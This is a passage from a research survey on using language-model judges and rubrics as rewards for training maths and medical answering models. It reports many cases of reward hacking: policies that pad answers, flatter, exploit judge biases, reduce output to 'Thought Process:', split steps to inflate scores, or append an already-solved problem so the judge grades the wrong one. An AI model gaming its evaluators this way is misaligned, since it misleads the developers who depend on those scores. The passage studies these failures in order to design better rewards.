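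Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this method on medical and scientific questions. They trained small Qwen models against rubrics from an existing collection, then had a panel of three stronger models judge the same answers by the same criteria. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other in two related benchmarks. The table shows how often, before training, five candidate judges disagreed with the panel's majority. The figures are shares of all verdicts, so they aren't directly comparable with false-positive and false-negative rates.

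| Judge | Credited wrongly, medicine | Refused wrongly, medicine | Credited wrongly, science | Refused wrongly, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The team used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in training and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

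HealthBench, a separate medical test, gave a similar result. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Just over a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. In about another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

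### A bad judge or a bad rubric?

Suppose a rubric for a proof requires the writer to name a theorem and check its conditions. A judge that gives credit for the name alone is misapplying the rubric. But if the proof meets every criterion and still contains a false lemma that no criterion covers, the problem is in the rubric, and a better judge won't fix it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found both kinds of fault. Gupta and Joshi report that even after a model was trained with the strong judge, language models that compared answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Language models that followed the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, which had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria only required an answer to mention something, and none had a negative weight, so adding claims usually raised the score.

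Language models judged this comparison, so the 78.4% doesn't measure human preference. Such judges are known to favour long answers, but here they preferred the model that covered less.

Better rubrics can help. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had reference answers, and 32.0 when they didn't. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make a rubric harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some of its criteria at each training step, so that an answer built to a fixed template can't rely on the same credit each time. This doesn't help with a quality that isn't in the rubric.

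### How easily can a policy fool a judge?

Some LLM judges accept wrong answers more often than the verifier that Cai and colleagues tested, which accepted 33.6% of them on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that tested judges on responses consisting only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Learned judges can also be too strict. One reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

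Judges can also have subtler biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and verbosity among the ways a policy can get a higher score from a judge. To study this, Gupta and Joshi deliberately gave judges eight biases. They report that policies learned to exploit six of them within 68 to 478 training steps and never found the other two.

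Researchers can make a judge harder to fool by training it on the inputs that fooled it. In one study in the survey, this reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Another study in the survey found that nine leading judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Under the usual formula for correlated votes, n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors, so nine are equivalent to two if ρ is about 0.44.

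Stronger judges can also make exploitation harder to detect. One experiment compared judges that reason before answering with judges that don't. Policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that the stronger judge used for evaluation also overrated, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta, 2026) offers a more promising approach. The team first trained a judge on tasks with known answers, using outputs from the policy it would later score. This judge provided a better reward than prompted judges, including a larger one, or judges trained on other models' outputs. Training the judge this way addresses the problem of a judge that falls behind its policy, at least where known answers are available.

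A judge can also be more accurate than a rule. People agreed with o3 on 94% of 168 complicated mathematical answers that o3 and a rule-based matcher graded differently.

### Rigour, brevity and insight

DeepSeekMath-V2's reward mainly measures rigour. The prover is instructed to write a solution that is easy to follow, but the three scores depend on whether the steps are correct, complete and clearly shown. The scoring doesn't penalise length, and a proof that cites a published result can't get full marks unless it also proves that result, so the reward favours long, self-contained arguments. This rule makes sense in a contest, where a citation could hide the whole difficulty, but it would make research papers very hard to read.

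The labelling instructions for ProofVerifier come slightly closer to judging exposition, since they also require the proof to be well organised and free of ambiguous symbols. But these conditions are part of a single verdict, so a model gets no extra reward for writing more clearly than the minimum needed to pass.

Brevity is easier to reward because a program can count steps, as with AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic. In ordinary prose, a model can manipulate the count. *ScalePRM* describes a policy trained against a judge that marked every step. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many tiny ones. A solution with one wrong step out of four has a share of 75%, but splitting each of the three correct steps into five raises it to 94%. When a different formula divided the reward by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution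 into a single step.

A more careful design would give a correct proof a small bonus for quality, but GRPO makes it hard to keep the bonus's effect small. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, a pure correctness reward provides no signal. If a clarity judge then gives one of them 1.01 instead of 1, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as if it had been the only correct proof in the group. The size of the bonus cancels out because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. On problems that the model already solves, the judge's scores, including any errors, would therefore determine the whole update. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits that division, which would keep the effect in proportion to the bonus.

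R1's language-consistency reward and OpenAI's prover-verifier game each encouraged one aspect of clarity, with some loss of accuracy. Measures such as ProofRank's compressibility could in principle become rewards, but training would then encourage the policy to exploit them.

Insight is even harder to turn into a reward, and none of those described here measures it. A judge of insight would need examples that experts agree on, but the IMProofBench graders disagreed about insight nearly a third of the time.

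### Are a few expert labels enough?

DeepSeekMath-V2's contest results support the view that a limited set of expert labels can be enough to start with, and that automation can do the rest. *ScalePRM* goes further and uses no human labels or answer keys to train its judge. A language model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label of every step. These labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the resulting judge averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained by matching final answers. At first, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding a different problem that it had already solved to the end of its answer, which led the judge to grade the wrong problem. The team had to add strict format rules to stop this.

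All six benchmarks have known answers, so the researchers could tell when the reward stopped tracking accuracy. Proofs and clarity have no answer key, so a reward for either couldn't be checked this way.

Critics can object that DeepSeek's automatic labels pass on errors. Suppose the prover writes 1,000 new proofs, of which 500 are sound and 50 have a flaw that the verifier can't detect. If the verifier rejects all the other flawed proofs and accepts every sound one, 550 proofs get a label of 1, and 9% of those labels are wrong. The prover gets full reward for proofs with the undetected flaw, so training doesn't discourage it, and the next verifier is trained to accept such proofs. In each round, the team also started the prover from the trained verifier, so the prover is likely to make errors that the verifier can't detect.

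The expert grading suggests that such blind spots did little harm on contest problems. Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. But contest proofs are short and use familiar methods, and the experts checked proofs for only 84 problems, 24 from the contests and 60 from one benchmark. No similar test supports the automatic labels in research mathematics, where unfamiliar arguments are more common.

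A few expert labels may be enough for rigour if experts keep grading a random sample of new proofs, including those that passed every automatic check. For clarity, readers would need to go through a similar sample, and they could say where they got lost or try to explain the argument afterwards. Without those readers, developers couldn't tell whether a policy had learned to write clearly or only to produce features that raise its judge's clarity score.
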